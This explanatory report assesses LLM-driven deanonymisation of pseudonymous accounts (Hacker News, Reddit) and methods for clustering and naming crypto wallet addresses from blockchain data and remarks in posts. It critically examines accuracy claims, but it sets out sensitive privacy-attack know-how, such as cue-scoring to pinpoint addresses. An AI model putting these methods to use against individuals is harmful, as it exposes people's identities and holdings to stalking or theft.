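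A match three times as strong as its opponent should win three out of four comparisons. The tournament took 15 rounds of about 2,500 comparisons, or about 37,500 in total, whereas comparing every pair of matches would have taken about 12.5 million. A tournament needs many proposed matches, so it doesn't help when the target is one person.

The tournament raised recall at 99% precision from 20.3% to 38.4% for the Reddit histories, but in the film experiment it cut recall at 90% precision from 8.7% to 3.6%. According to the preprint, a strong model had already scored the film matches, and the tournament replaced its scores with the output of a much weaker one.

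An attacker can't tell from either ranking alone where to stop accepting matches. The researchers could find the point at which 99% of the matches were correct because they knew the correct matches. An attacker would have to estimate that point from accounts whose owners they already knew.

### LinkedIn pages and Hacker News accounts

The February preprint reports three experiments testing the attack. Every person searched for had a true match in the candidate pool, which makes the task easier than it often is in practice.

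| Experiment | Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | Netflix-style matching | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| | Search alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| | Search and reasoning, with confidence scores | 54.2% | 45.1% |
| Reddit histories split in time | Netflix-style matching | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| | Search alone | 38.3% | 16.0% |
| | Search and reasoning | 47.8% | 20.3% |
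| | Search, reasoning and tournament | 67.3% | 38.4% |
| Reddit film communities | Search and reasoning, with confidence scores | 8.5% | 2.8% |

For the LinkedIn experiment, the researchers collected the LinkedIn pages that 987 people had linked to from their Hacker News profiles. They anonymised the Hacker News accounts as they had for the agent and mixed them with about 89,000 others.

At 99% precision, the Netflix-style method found one person, search alone found about 43, and the full attack found about 445, with four or five wrong matches in the full attack. The Netflix-style method also used a language model, to fill in the 332 attributes from the Hacker News posts. The method ranked the right account first for 5.1% of the people, but its scores separated right matches from wrong ones so poorly that almost none could be kept at 99% precision.

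Letting the checking model reason for longer made no real difference to recall at 90% precision, but raised it from 36.0% to 45.1% at 99% precision. Extra reasoning seems to help mainly with distinguishing near-certain matches from likely ones.

The 45.1% figure is uncertain. In a separate analysis of how pool size affects the results, the researchers report 33.0% for what appears to be the same test, and they don't explain the difference. The two analyses agree to within about one percentage point at 90% precision, but results at 99% precision are bound to be unstable. An attack at that level can make only four or five mistakes, so a couple of wrong matches with high scores can force it to abstain on many correct ones. Both figures are far above the 4.4% for search alone.

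### Reddit histories split in time

The researchers split in two the Reddit histories of people who had commented for at least three years. They discarded a year of comments from the middle so that the halves wouldn't discuss the same news or the same house move. Each half had at least 100 comments. The attack had to match 5,000 earlier halves to the right later halves in a pool of 10,000.

The full attack matched 38.4% of them, or about 1,920 people, at 99% precision. The Netflix-style method, which compared the Reddit communities where people had posted, matched 0.2%. Many people evidently keep mentioning the same city, profession and hobbies for years, so opening a new account doesn't help them much if they mention the same details there.

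The February paper's headline figure of 68% recall at 90% precision most likely comes from this experiment, although the final results table gives 67.3%. The researchers don't say where the figure comes from. The LinkedIn attack came closer, at 68.3% with a pool of 1,000 accounts, but it is a less likely source because the abstract says "up to 68%" and that attack reached 82% with 100 candidates and 90% with ten. The ICLR abstract of *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* also fits the split in time as the source, since it mentions the LinkedIn and film experiments but leaves out both that split and the 68%.

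If so, the headline figure measures how often the attack matches two halves of a Reddit user's history. Both halves are pseudonymous, so a match shows that they have the same author but not who that person is. In the LinkedIn experiment, which matched accounts to named people, the corresponding figure for the full pool is 54%.

### Film fans and how much a person must reveal

The film experiment used 9,781 people who had posted in r/movies, Reddit's largest film forum, and in at least one of five smaller film communities during 2024. The researchers treated each person's posts in r/movies as one account and their posts in the smaller communities as another. Everyone had mentioned at least one film in both accounts, but 48% had mentioned only one.

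Recall was low, at 8.5%, mainly because the researchers kept only film titles, ratings and dates so that they could compare the attack with the Netflix method. They left out anything else people mentioned while discussing films, such as a job or home town. A real attacker would keep such details and probably match more people.

The Reddit film data was also much vaguer than the Netflix data. Narayanan and Shmatikov mostly simulated an attacker's knowledge by taking ratings from a subscriber's own record and adding errors. Reddit users rarely give numerical ratings, so a language model had to guess them from the tone of a comment. The date of a comment showed when someone discussed a film, which could be years after they saw it. This is why knowing two films was enough to identify most Netflix subscribers but very few Reddit users.

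Recall rose steeply with the number of films that a person had mentioned on both sides:

| Films in common | People | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |

The extra films may not explain the whole increase, because people with ten films in common probably also write more about each film and have more unusual tastes. Still, the pattern suggests that matching depends on how many distinctive details appear in both accounts. A thousand comments on one account won't help an attacker much if the other account never discusses the same subjects.

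Opinions about coins probably help identify people in much the same way as opinions about films, and liking Bitcoin is about as distinctive as liking a blockbuster. Personal details are far more revealing. In a plain-language summary of *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen warns that the combination of details such as a city, a job, a conference and a niche hobby is often unique. A crypto holder can easily mention all four without discussing a transaction.

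## How far the measured accuracy carries to real pseudonymous users

The main results in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* come from conditions that favoured the attacker. The candidate pool held at most about 89,000 accounts, the right account was always in it, and its owner had not been trying to hide. An attacker looking for a stranger's account can't count on any of these conditions. The researchers also estimated the attack's accuracy in harder conditions, though some estimates have much better support than others.

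### Larger pools

The researchers ran the LinkedIn attack on six pools of Hacker News accounts, from ten accounts up to the full 89,000, and fitted a straight line to recall at 90% precision:

recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(N)

N is the number of candidates. Each time N grows tenfold, its logarithm rises by one and the attacker loses about nine percentage points.

| Candidates | Measured recall | Recall on the fitted line |
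|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.0% | 89.5% |
| 100 | 82.0% | 80.6% |
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 71.7% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 62.8% |
| 30,000 | 59.0% | 58.6% |
| 89,000 | 55.2% | 54.4% |
| 1 million | not tested | 45.1% |
| 100 million | not tested | 27.3% |

The 45% forecast for one million candidates is a reasonable guess, because that pool is about 11 times the largest tested and the fitted line stays within 3.5 percentage points of every measurement. The 27% forecast for 100 million is much less certain, because that pool is more than 1,100 times the largest tested. It also rises to 35% if the line is fitted without the pools of 10 and 100, which hardly resemble a real search. The same change raises the forecast for one million from 45% to 49%.

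Extrapolating from the Reddit histories split in time gives a result less favorable to the attacker. Recall was 67% in a pool of 10,000 candidates. Using pools of 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the researchers extrapolated to about 35% recall among one million, but warned that the margin of error is large. Between 10,000 and one million, recall falls about 16 points with each tenfold increase in candidates, nearly twice the drop in the LinkedIn extrapolation. If that trend continued, recall would be only about 3% among 100 million candidates.

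Recall may not follow a straight line. In *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) studied how the share of people a method identifies correctly falls as the pool grows. They found that straight lines on a logarithmic scale, and other simple curves, often greatly overestimate or underestimate that share. In one of their examples, a method identifies 99% of people in a pool of 100 and 80% in a pool of 1,000. For a pool of 10,000, a straight line through those points predicts 61%, but their model predicts 21%.

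Rocher and colleagues' model was more accurate than the simple curves, but its forecasts were also poor for pools much larger than those tested. For methods based on machine learning, its typical error was about 10 percentage points for pools ten times larger and 23 points for pools 1,000 times larger. Picking a number at random gave a typical error of 29 points for pools 1,000 times larger. They measured success when the attacker always guesses, so their error figures don't apply exactly to recall at 90% precision, but they are a good reason not to rely on the 27% figure.

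The line could also be too pessimistic. In *Expanding the attack surface*, an attack on location and grocery shopping records lost accuracy more and more slowly as the dataset grew. Rocher and colleagues found big differences between kinds of data. Their model predicts that one face recognition system would still identify 62% of people from a single photograph in a pool of everyone on Earth, while a method for recognising authors by their writing quickly loses accuracy beyond 100 to 1,000 people. The February attack relies mainly on facts about people's lives, and nobody has measured how accurately those facts identify people among millions of candidates.

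Pool size is a crude measure of difficulty. Adding a million gardeners to a pool of programmers should barely affect the search for a programmer, because few of the gardeners' profiles will resemble the programmer's. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, make the same point about face recognition, where doubling the number of men in a database makes it harder to identify a man but not noticeably harder to identify a woman.

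### When most people have no match

Many of the people an attacker searches for will have no account in the pool. The attacker should abstain on all of them, and any account it proposes is a false alarm. The researchers give this formula for the effect on precision:

Precision(π) = π·TPR ÷ (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

- π is the share of people searched for who have a match in the pool.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of matchable people whom the attacker matches correctly. It is another name for recall.
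- FMR, the false match rate, is the share of matchable people for whom the attacker picks a wrong account.
- FPIR, the false positive identification rate, is the share of people without a match for whom the attacker picks an account anyway.

Suppose an attacker has a leaked list of 10,000 customers of a crypto company and looks for their accounts on a forum. With invented rates of 0.45 for TPR, 0.03 for FMR and 0.02 for FPIR, the results depend heavily on how many customers use the forum:

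| Customers with an account | Right matches | Wrong matches for people with an account | False alarms for people without one | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (π = 1) | 4,500 | 300 | 0 | 94% |
| 1,000 (π = 0.1) | 450 | 30 | 180 | 68% |
| 100 (π = 0.01) | 45 | 3 | 198 | 18% |

The attack is the same in all three rows. In the last row, the 2% false alarm rate applies to 9,900 people, while the 45% recall applies to only 100. The attacker therefore gets 246 matches, 201 of them wrong, and can't tell which are wrong.

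A stricter confidence cut-off would reduce the false alarms. To test the limits of this, the researchers added 5,000 Reddit users whose later posts were not in the pool. They ran this test without the tournament, and concluded that recall at 90% precision stays at 9% or more even if only one person in 10,000 has a match. This surprised them, and they conjecture that the attack can pick out identifiable people even where they are very rare.

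The test is far too small to support the figure of 9% recall at 90% precision when only one person in 10,000 has a match. If an attacker searches for ten million people and 1,000 of them have a match, 9% recall means finding 90. To reach 90% precision, the attacker can make no more than ten wrong matches, even though almost ten million people have no match, so the false positive identification rate (FPIR) has to be about one in a million or lower.

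The researchers measured the false-alarm rate on only about 5,000 people who had no match to find. A single false alarm among them would mean a rate of one in 5,000. At that rate, a search for ten million people would produce about 2,000 false alarms, and precision would be about 4%. The 9% figure must therefore come from a confidence cut-off at which the test produced no false alarms.

The test produced no false alarms in 5,000 attempts, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.0006. That is the 95% upper confidence limit given by a standard rule of thumb, 3 divided by the number of attempts. At that rate, the attacker would get about 6,000 false alarms along with the 90 right matches, and precision would be about 1.5%. The researchers don't make this calculation, but it needs only their formula and the size of their test. The experiment is therefore consistent with a true precision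 anywhere from 1.5% to above 90%.

The zero FPIR also explains why recall levelled off at 9% instead of continuing to fall as matches became rarer. When FPIR is zero, π cancels out of the precision formula, leaving TPR ÷ (TPR + FMR), so precision does not depend on what share of people have a match.

The test can support 9% recall at 90% precision only when at least one person in about 18 has a match. This assumes that the false alarm rate for people without a match (FPIR) is no higher than 0.0006, and that the attack picks almost no wrong accounts for people who have one. To show the same accuracy when one person in 10,000 has a match, the researchers would need to test roughly three million people without a match and get no false alarms. They acknowledge that results for very rare matches vary a lot between runs, and give this as one reason for not testing their strongest attack this way.

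Larger pools probably also make false alarms more common. Argueta and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a bigger face database tends to contain a closer lookalike of someone who isn't in it. In their own experiment, they put the most similar wrong face from databases of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 photographs in police-style line-ups. The larger the database, the more likely participants were to identify the wrong person, and the more confident they were in the mistake. Language models may also become overconfident when a stranger's profile fits unusually well. The preprint's false-alarm rate comes from a pool of 10,000 accounts, so the rate could be higher on a platform with millions.

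### People who were not hiding

The February researchers accept that their choice of test subjects may exaggerate recall. People who link their accounts to their names may not care much about anonymity, and two halves of one account are probably more alike than a person's official and secret accounts.

The preprint argues, however, that the false-positive rate carries over to real attacks, because a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to make more wrong guesses about average users than about the people tested. On this argument, any match the attacker proposes is likely to be correct in any setting.

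When people reveal less, the attacker may mostly abstain, as the web-searching agent usually did with the Reddit career posters. But precision still falls if the attacker makes fewer right guesses and just as many wrong ones. At the invented rates used earlier, if everyone has a match, the attacker makes 45 right guesses and three wrong ones per 100 people, for a precision of 94%. If users are more guarded and the right guesses fall to five while the wrong ones stay at three, precision drops to 63%.

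The rate of wrong guesses may also change. The agent named the wrong person for 3% of the career posters, 7% of the Hacker News users and 20% of the Reddit academics. The Reddit groups were small and the agent had no adjustable cut-off, so this is only a rough test of the argument. A better test, which the researchers don't report doing, would apply the cut-off that gave 90% precision in one bulk experiment to another without changing it.

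Calibration also differs greatly between models. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), the November study from Iyyer's group, asked models to name the author of a text and state their confidence. When Claude Fable 5.2 stated at least 25% confidence, it was right 87% of the time. Wrong answers with a stated confidence of at least 80% made up 0.3% of all its answers, compared with 3.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 5.1% for the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. This was a different task, but even 0.3% is 3,000 times the false alarm rate that the one-in-10,000 claim requires.

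More fundamentally, none of the people whose identities were known in the February experiments was trying to hide. Someone who is hiding might use a new account for each subject, post rarely, or change details about their life. For the split Reddit histories, the researchers required a minimum number of comments and placed the split so that the shorter half had as many comments as possible. Their recall figures therefore describe long-standing users who comment often, and could be far too high for someone who opens an account, asks two questions about a stuck transfer and never returns.

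Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to disguise the author's style while keeping the content. Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 16.8% to 10.4% on Reddit comments, and from about 41% to 15% on a set of private peer reviews. Such rewriting would probably reduce the February attack's accuracy less, because that attack depends mostly on facts, which the rewriting preserved. Leaving out the facts should work better, but the February paper includes no test of this.

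The tests were harder than some real cases in one respect, because the attacker had no usernames. Many real users have the same username on several sites, and an attacker can find their accounts with an ordinary search engine.

### What the models may have remembered

The language models may have seen some of the test data during training. The February researchers suspect that most training datasets include Hacker News and Reddit but not LinkedIn profiles. A model could still have learned some of the right answers, because the Hacker News users had linked to their LinkedIn profiles from their public Hacker News profiles.

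The researchers reply that memorization can't be the whole explanation, because the models did better when they reasoned for longer. In the film experiment, more reasoning raised recall at 90% precision from 5.2% to 8.5%. They add that memorization wouldn't make the threat less real, because many social networks are in the training data and an attacker would benefit from whatever the models have memorized about their users.

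Reasoning can also help a model recall what it has memorized, which weakens the first reply. Desai and colleagues varied how long models could reason before naming the author of a Reddit comment, and asked each model to rate its familiarity with each account. For accounts that Fable 5.2 rated as slightly familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to around 40% at the highest. For accounts it rated as very familiar, accuracy stayed near 90%. For unfamiliar ones, it was zero until the highest setting, where it reached 8%. The slightly familiar group had only 19 accounts, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Still, a gain would be expected if longer reasoning helped the model recall accounts it had only weakly memorized.

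Other parts of the February results are harder to explain by memory. In the LinkedIn experiment, the search step alone reached 26% recall at 90% precision, and it only compared embeddings of short summaries. In the Reddit experiment with histories split in time, the models that chose between candidates read lists of traits, not the original posts, so they couldn't recognise anyone's wording. Memory probably contributed to the results, but there is no good estimate of how much.

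The second reply is right about people whose posts are in the training data, but it doesn't help predict accuracy for anyone else. Desai and colleagues used Reddit comments written after the models' training data ended, so the models had to recognise the author from earlier writing. Fable 5.2 named the right account for only 2% of comments by people who had not been active in that community during the previous year, and 13% of those by people with 1 to 50 posts there. A new account, or one used only in a private chat group, has little or no writing in the training data.

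A community's subject also seems to affect how easily its members can be identified. Fable 5.2 correctly identified who wrote 79% of comments in a forum about the programming language C++, but only 13% in one about anthropology. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI companies may collect more text about programming because it helps their models write code. If so, Hacker News could be an unusually easy place to identify people, because many of its users are programmers. None of these tests has a separate figure for cryptocurrency forums, where users range from professional developers to people who have just bought their first coin.

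Researchers could test whether the models are inferring identities or remembering them from training by repeating the bulk attack on accounts created after the training data ended. The attack would then have to rely on information in those accounts.

### Checks by other researchers

No independent team seems to have published a replication or detailed critique of the bulk attack as of early December 2026. The attack would be hard to replicate exactly without the February team's code, but other researchers could build a similar system from the published description.

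The 2026 studies by Wen and Li and by Desai and colleagues support the general finding that language models can identify people from their words. But neither team searched a large fixed pool in which most people had no match, so their results can't confirm the February estimates for rare matches. The December profiling study by Paleka and colleagues is not independent, and it did not test matching pseudonymous accounts.

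Rocher and colleagues criticized straight-line forecasts in January 2025, before the February 2026 paper appeared, so their criticism isn't a response to it. They also warn against taking comfort from a low average. If a method identifies only 5% of people, those 5% are still exposed, and an attacker may be able to find the people who stand out most.

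## How addresses are grouped and named from blockchain and network data

Long before language models could help, researchers and tracing companies could start from one address, find others with the same owner, and sometimes name that owner. Most of their methods use amounts, times and links between addresses, so the software doesn't need to understand language. Grouping addresses that probably belong to one owner, called address clustering, makes every leak more serious because a name found for one address then applies to the whole group.

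### Clustering on Bitcoin

Paying with bitcoin is a little like paying with banknotes. The payer can't spend part of a coin, so the wallet hands over one or more whole coins and sends the surplus back to the payer as change, often at a new address. Suppose someone has 0.3 bitcoin at address A and 0.5 at address B, and buys something for 0.6:

| Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|
| A: 0.3 | S: 0.6 |
| B: 0.5 | C: 0.1999 |

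The remaining 0.0001 is the transaction fee. An observer doesn't know which output is the payment, but can learn a lot from two rules.

Under the multi-input rule, A and B have the same owner, because spending from both requires the secret keys to both. The change rule identifies the output that went back to the payer. Prices are often round numbers, which suggests that 0.6 was the payment. Also, if 0.1999 had been the payment, A alone would have covered it and the wallet would not have needed B. So C is probably the buyer's new address. If the buyer later spends the coins at C together with coins at a fourth address, that address joins the cluster too.

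*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering* (Harrigan and Fretter, 2016) attributes the success of the multi-input rule partly to people reusing addresses and combining coins when they could have avoided it. A single transaction that combines coins from two clusters joins them permanently.

The rule fails when several people combine their payments in one transaction, a technique called CoinJoin. If A and B belonged to two strangers, the observer would wrongly merge everything the strangers own. Mistakes about change are just as damaging. An observer who took S for the change would add the shop to the buyer's cluster, and a few more such mistakes would add the shop's other customers too. Researchers call this cluster collapse.

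Möser and Narayanan (2021), in *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin*, tested 26 versions of the change rule on 35 million transactions in which the owner's later spending had revealed the change. Most versions made few mistakes but found only 10% to 30% of the change outputs. At low error rates, a machine-learning model that combined the versions found twice as many change outputs as a majority vote did. But when the researchers applied the model's most confident predictions to the whole blockchain, clusters belonging to unrelated owners merged, and they had to add constraints to prevent this. A low error rate per transaction evidently doesn't rule out such merging, because each error can join thousands of addresses.

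Measurements of the multi-input rule vary widely. A flaw in one wallet program once exposed the addresses of 37,585 wallets, and the rule linked an average of 69% of each wallet's addresses, according to *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019). *How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering* (Müller, Elsner and colleagues, 2026) tested the rule on records that European crypto companies were legally required to give the authorities. The rule never merged two of the reported companies, and it linked 71% of the address pairs that belonged to the same company. But one large company accounted for much of that success. When the researchers also counted unreported addresses in the clusters, precision was 0.36 and recall 0.44, and for some companies the rule failed almost completely.

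The 0.36 figure could be too low if the companies' reports were incomplete, since some of the extra addresses might belong to them. Companies also handle coins differently from private holders, so neither figure applies directly to someone with a dozen addresses. Still, a cluster produced by this rule alone needs checking before anyone treats it as a list of one person's holdings.

### Clustering on Ethereum

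An Ethereum address works more like a bank account. An ordinary payment has one sender and one recipient, and any unspent balance stays at the sender's address. There are no joint inputs and no change, so neither Bitcoin rule applies. But Ethereum users tend to reuse the same few addresses, so there are usually fewer to group.

One replacement relies on how exchanges receive money. An exchange typically gives each customer a personal deposit address and forwards whatever arrives there to its main address. *Tutela* (2022) describes an open-source privacy tool that finds deposit addresses by looking for ones that pass on nearly the same amount soon after receiving it. If two addresses send ether to the same deposit address, they probably belong to the same customer, although one could belong to someone else who was repaying that customer.

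Users' habits can also help link their addresses. In *Blockchain is Watching You* (2020), Béres, Seres and colleagues compared addresses by the hours they were active, the fees they paid and the other addresses they dealt with. To check their matches, they used the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), a public directory that translates readable names such as alice.eth into addresses. For each of the 129 names they found with exactly two addresses, they started with one address and tried to pick out the other from 3,321 candidates.

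Fees were the weakest clue and active hours did better, but the best results came from combining two methods that compare addresses by their place in the network of payments. The combination gained 1.6 bits of information on average. Each bit halves the anonymity set, the group of addresses that still fit everything the attacker knows, so 1.6 bits cut it to about a third:

3,321 ÷ 2^1.6 ≈ 1,100 addresses

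This is better than guessing, but far from enough to find someone. With 100 million candidates, the same gain would still leave about 33 million. Habits are more useful for choosing among a few addresses an attacker already suspects.

### Putting a name to an address

The easiest way to name an address is to find where its owner published it. In 2011, Fergal Reid and Martin Harrigan combined the Bitcoin ledger with addresses that people had posted on forums. Anyone can do this, often with just a search engine.

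ENS names are just as public. Béres and colleagues found 890 of them in the names and descriptions of Twitter profiles. Some of the addresses behind these names had transacted with gambling and adult services, so their owners had effectively linked that history to their profiles.

Companies that track online shoppers can link purchases to bitcoin transactions using data the public can't see. Many shops let advertising and analytics companies run trackers on their pages, and a tracker on a checkout page may collect the price and approximate time of payment. The company can then convert the price into bitcoin at that moment's exchange rate and look for a matching transaction. Goldfeder, Kalodner and colleagues (2017), in *When the cookie meets the blockchain*, found that at least 53 of 130 shops that accepted bitcoin passed payment details to outside companies, at least 40 in all. With realistic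 uncertainty about price and time, only one transaction matched in over 60% of cases, and at most five matched in the vast majority.

Some shops made the matching unnecessary by sending trackers the payment address itself, and many also sent the customer's name or email address. The researchers bought 21 items to test the whole attack. In 20 of 25 pairs of purchases, a tracker that saw both could identify the wallet, even though the researchers had first mixed their coins with other people's. These measurements are nine years old, and some browsers now block many trackers. But tracking companies may still have their old logs, and the transactions remain on the blockchain permanently.

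Exchanges hold the most dependable names, since many must check their customers' identities. *Argumentation Schemes for Blockchain Deanonymization* (2023) describes a link to an exchange as arguably the most important information about a cluster, because the police can then ask the exchange who the customer is. A burglar would instead need a data breach, a dishonest employee or a public filing like the one in the Celsius bankruptcy.

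### Wallet software that reveals its user's addresses

A browser-extension wallet usually gets balances from a remote server and sends transactions through it. If the wallet looks up several addresses together, the server's operator can infer that they probably belong to one person, even if the addresses have never transacted with each other on the blockchain.

Wang and colleagues tested 85 of the most popular wallet extensions for Chrome, with about 35 million users in total. They found that routine requests to servers revealed links between a user's addresses. Most of the Ethereum wallets also handled disconnection inconsistently and kept exposing addresses to websites after the user had withdrawn access. Many wallets could also be detected by outside content embedded in a page, such as an advert. This could let a tracker follow someone across sites that have nothing to do with crypto,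 without the person clicking on anything.

None of this requires hacking. *Study of 85 Crypto Wallet Extensions Finds Address Leaks* (2026), published by The Hacker News, a security news site unrelated to the programmers' forum, notes that the wallets were working as designed. A website that already has a visitor's name or email address can link it to whatever the wallet reveals.

Earlier studies found similar problems. *Is Your Wallet Snitching On You?* (Shinde, 2023) reports that 211 of 616 crypto applications and 13 of 100 wallets sent users' addresses to third parties. *What's in Your Wallet?*, a study of financial applications on Ethereum, found that one tracker could record addresses on more than 56% of the sites tested.

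The companies that run the servers, websites and trackers can collect this data, but it doesn't normally appear on the public web. An agent that searches the web would find it only if somebody leaked or published it.

### What analytics firms sell

Chainalysis and TRM Labs sell software that combines many of these methods, mainly to investigators and to companies that must check where their customers' money comes from. The software traces payments and labels clusters with the names of exchanges, criminal markets and other services. Arkham, which is closer to what crypto holders fear, runs a public website that labels addresses with their supposed owners, including individuals, and a marketplace where people can offer money for an owner's identity.

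Money Laundering News (2024), a blog by the law firm Ballard Spahr, explains how Chainalysis's Reactor software attributes addresses. Reactor first applies the multi-input rule, then looks for patterns of behaviour typical of a particular service, and finally adds outside information from exchanges, court documents and data leaks. Chainalysis says it has hundreds of rules for individual services, and that it can check its clusters because customers such as exchanges share thousands of their own addresses with it every day.

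People still do much of the work of naming addresses, and *SoK* (2025), a survey of compliance technology, notes that attribution databases need continuous manual curation. Two sources may spell the same exchange's name differently, and software may then treat it as two companies. *Linking Cryptoasset Attribution Tags to Knowledge Graph Entities* (2025) uses a language model to match such labels. This is a modest task compared with identifying a person, but it suits language models because they fit most naturally into tracing when they process the text that accompanies blockchain records.

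### How often the firms are wrong

Court records and academic tests provide mixed evidence on how reliable automated attributions are. Cointelegraph Magazine has reported the view that they are often wrong and need human review.

The best-known challenge came in the case of a man whom a US jury convicted in 2024 of laundering money through Bitcoin Fog, a service that mixed people's coins. Prosecution experts had used Chainalysis's Reactor software to attribute more than 900,000 addresses to the service. The defence objected that nobody had peer-reviewed the software or established its error rate. According to the crypto outlet Atlas21, a Chainalysis witness said at a 2023 hearing that she was "unaware" of scientific evidence for its accuracy.

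The judge admitted the evidence anyway. An FBI analyst testified that exchange records obtained by subpoena consistently matched Reactor's attributions. The government also cited a cooperating defendant's review of clustered addresses, which put accuracy at 99.9146%. The judge called the software "highly reliable—and, if anything, conservative," though Fortune (2024) found some of the reasoning circular, such as the argument that law enforcement agencies around the world use it. Bitcoin Magazine reported that a defence expert from CipherTrace, a competitor, calculated a discrepancy of roughly 64% for the rules based on behaviour. Both sides' figures came from people with a stake in the case, so neither can replace an independent test.

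Researchers at Delft University of Technology ran one. Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg (2025), in *Ghost Clusters*, compared Chainalysis's attributions with the records of three criminal services that police had seized. Marrinan (2026), in *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity*, gives the results for each:

| Seized service | Share of addresses found | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| BestMixer | 25% | 0.01% |
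| Hansa Market | 79% | 0.15% |
| Wall Street Market | 95% | 0.11% |

Chainalysis rarely added a wrong address but sometimes missed most of the right ones. It advertises a false positive rate of about 0.01% and coverage of 95%. Going by Marrinan's figures, these are the best results from two different services, and no service had both.

The test may also have been too easy. An opinion piece reposted by MEXC argues that Chainalysis had access to data on these services when it built its clusters, so the results don't show how well its clustering would work on a new case. The Delft team found it hard to generalise after adding a second company's data.

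The low error rates are compatible with the much worse results from Müller and colleagues, who tested the multi-input rule by itself. Chainalysis adds other evidence and can leave out doubtful addresses. An amateur with free software would probably get results closer to those for the multi-input rule alone.

All of these tests also checked whether an address belonged to a service, which may have thousands of addresses. They don't measure how often a firm names the right private individual, and that step can fail even when the clustering is sound. At an appeal hearing in the Bitcoin Fog case in May 2026, judges questioned evidence that the defendant's personal account and accounts linked to the service had shared an IP address. L33tz and Baydakova report in *Sterlingov Appeal* that the prosecution pointed to logins only a minute apart. One judge replied that the expert had called it "likely"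 that the same person used the accounts, but hadn't said how often such an overlap would happen by chance. That rate matters because many strangers can share an IP address through the same VPN.

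## How remarks in posts narrow down a wallet address

Some people post their own wallet addresses. Chen and Norman (2022), in *Social Networks are Divulging Your Identity behind Crypto Addresses*, collected 8,551 Ethereum addresses that Reddit users had published, often to receive free tokens in a promotion. They also found 1,297 of them on Twitter. About 69% of the Reddit addresses had no balance and no transactions.

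Many people who talk about crypto never post an address, but they may mention what they bought, how much, or when. Such remarks are off-chain cues, information from outside the blockchain that an attacker can compare with recorded transactions. *Bitcoin Transaction Graph Analysis* (2015) gives the example of overhearing someone say they sent a friend $100 at noon the day before. In March 2012, about ten Bitcoin transactions would have been within $1 and five minutes of that description. More would fit in later years because more people were using Bitcoin.

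*Pseudonymity at Risk* (Smirnov, Schmid and Victor, 2026), published in a peer-reviewed privacy journal, comes closest to measuring the link from post to address. Victor works for TRM Labs, one of the tracing companies. The researchers measured how far different cues narrow down an Ethereum address, and separately counted how often such cues appear in tweets. They took the cues they measured from the blockchain itself and did not look for the addresses of the people who wrote the tweets.

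### What makes a cue strong

Smirnov and colleagues divide cues into two classes. Transaction cues are details of a single event, such as its time, amount, token, fee or recipient. "I swapped some ETH on Tuesday" contains cues of this kind. Account cues describe an address over a longer period and include the day it was first active, the tokens it holds and its balance. An example is "I've been on Ethereum since 2017."

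A cue's usefulness depends on its uniqueness (how few other addresses share the detail), its exactness (how precisely the person states it) and its credibility (how likely it is to be true). A weakness in any one of these can make a cue unreliable. A transfer of 1,834.27 tokens may be unique on the blockchain, but if the owner writes "about 1,800", many other transfers will fit. If the owner invented the transfer to impress people, the exact figure leads the attacker to somebody else.

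Some kinds of data are also more revealing than others. Every address is effectively unique. Amounts can take almost any value, but people often send round ones. A transaction time narrows the search more if it comes from Ethereum's early years, when few people were using it, than if it comes from a busy day in 2024. A token's name helps much more if the token is rare.

### Matching cues to addresses

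The simplest method is to make a list of all the addresses that fit each cue and keep only those that appear on every list:

S = S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ

The addresses in S form the anonymity set, and k is the number of addresses in it. If k is 1, only one address fits everything the attacker knows.

This method is unforgiving. If someone says they made a transfer on Monday when it was actually on Sunday, the right address drops out, and a stranger's may be left. For vague or doubtful cues, Smirnov and colleagues propose a score instead:

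score of an address = sum of (weight of each cue × how well the address fits it)

The weight reflects how unique, exact and credible the cue is. The fit ranges from 0 for no match to 1 for a good match.

The researchers illustrate this with an invented post by someone who started a year ago, has kept buying a token called LINK, and added "close to 1000 units last week." They give the token a weight of 0.40, the amount 0.25, the time of the purchase 0.20 and the age of the address 0.15. An amount within 10% of 1,000 gets full marks, and one within 50% gets half. A purchase time within a day of exactly one week before the post gets full marks, and one within seven days gets half. An address age within three months of a year gets full marks, and one within six months gets half.

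| Address | Moved LINK? | Amount | Days from expected date | Age in months | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 1,020 | 1 | 11 | 1.000 |
| B | Yes | 1,400 | 0 | 12 | 0.875 |
| C | Yes | 980 | 5 | 15 | 0.900 |
| D | Yes | 600 | 2 | 24 | 0.625 |
| E | No | 1,000 | 0 | 12 | 0.600 |

Address C, for example, loses only half the marks for time, so it scores 0.40 + 0.25 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.90. Address E fits the amount, date and age perfectly but comes last because it never moved any LINK. None of the five addresses would have matched if the search had required exactly 1,000 LINK moved exactly a week before the post.

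A score of 1.000 doesn't mean that address A belongs to the person who wrote the post. The score is not a probability, and some address will always come first, even if the writer's own address isn't on the list. This example has only five candidates, but on the real blockchain several addresses might tie for first place, since any transfer of 900 to 1,100 LINK within the right few days would get the maximum score for amount and time.

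Smirnov and colleagues did not test how often the scoring method finds the right address. In all their measurements, they used strict matching and assumed that every cue was true.

### Counting in bits

Information gain measures how much a cue shrinks the anonymity set:

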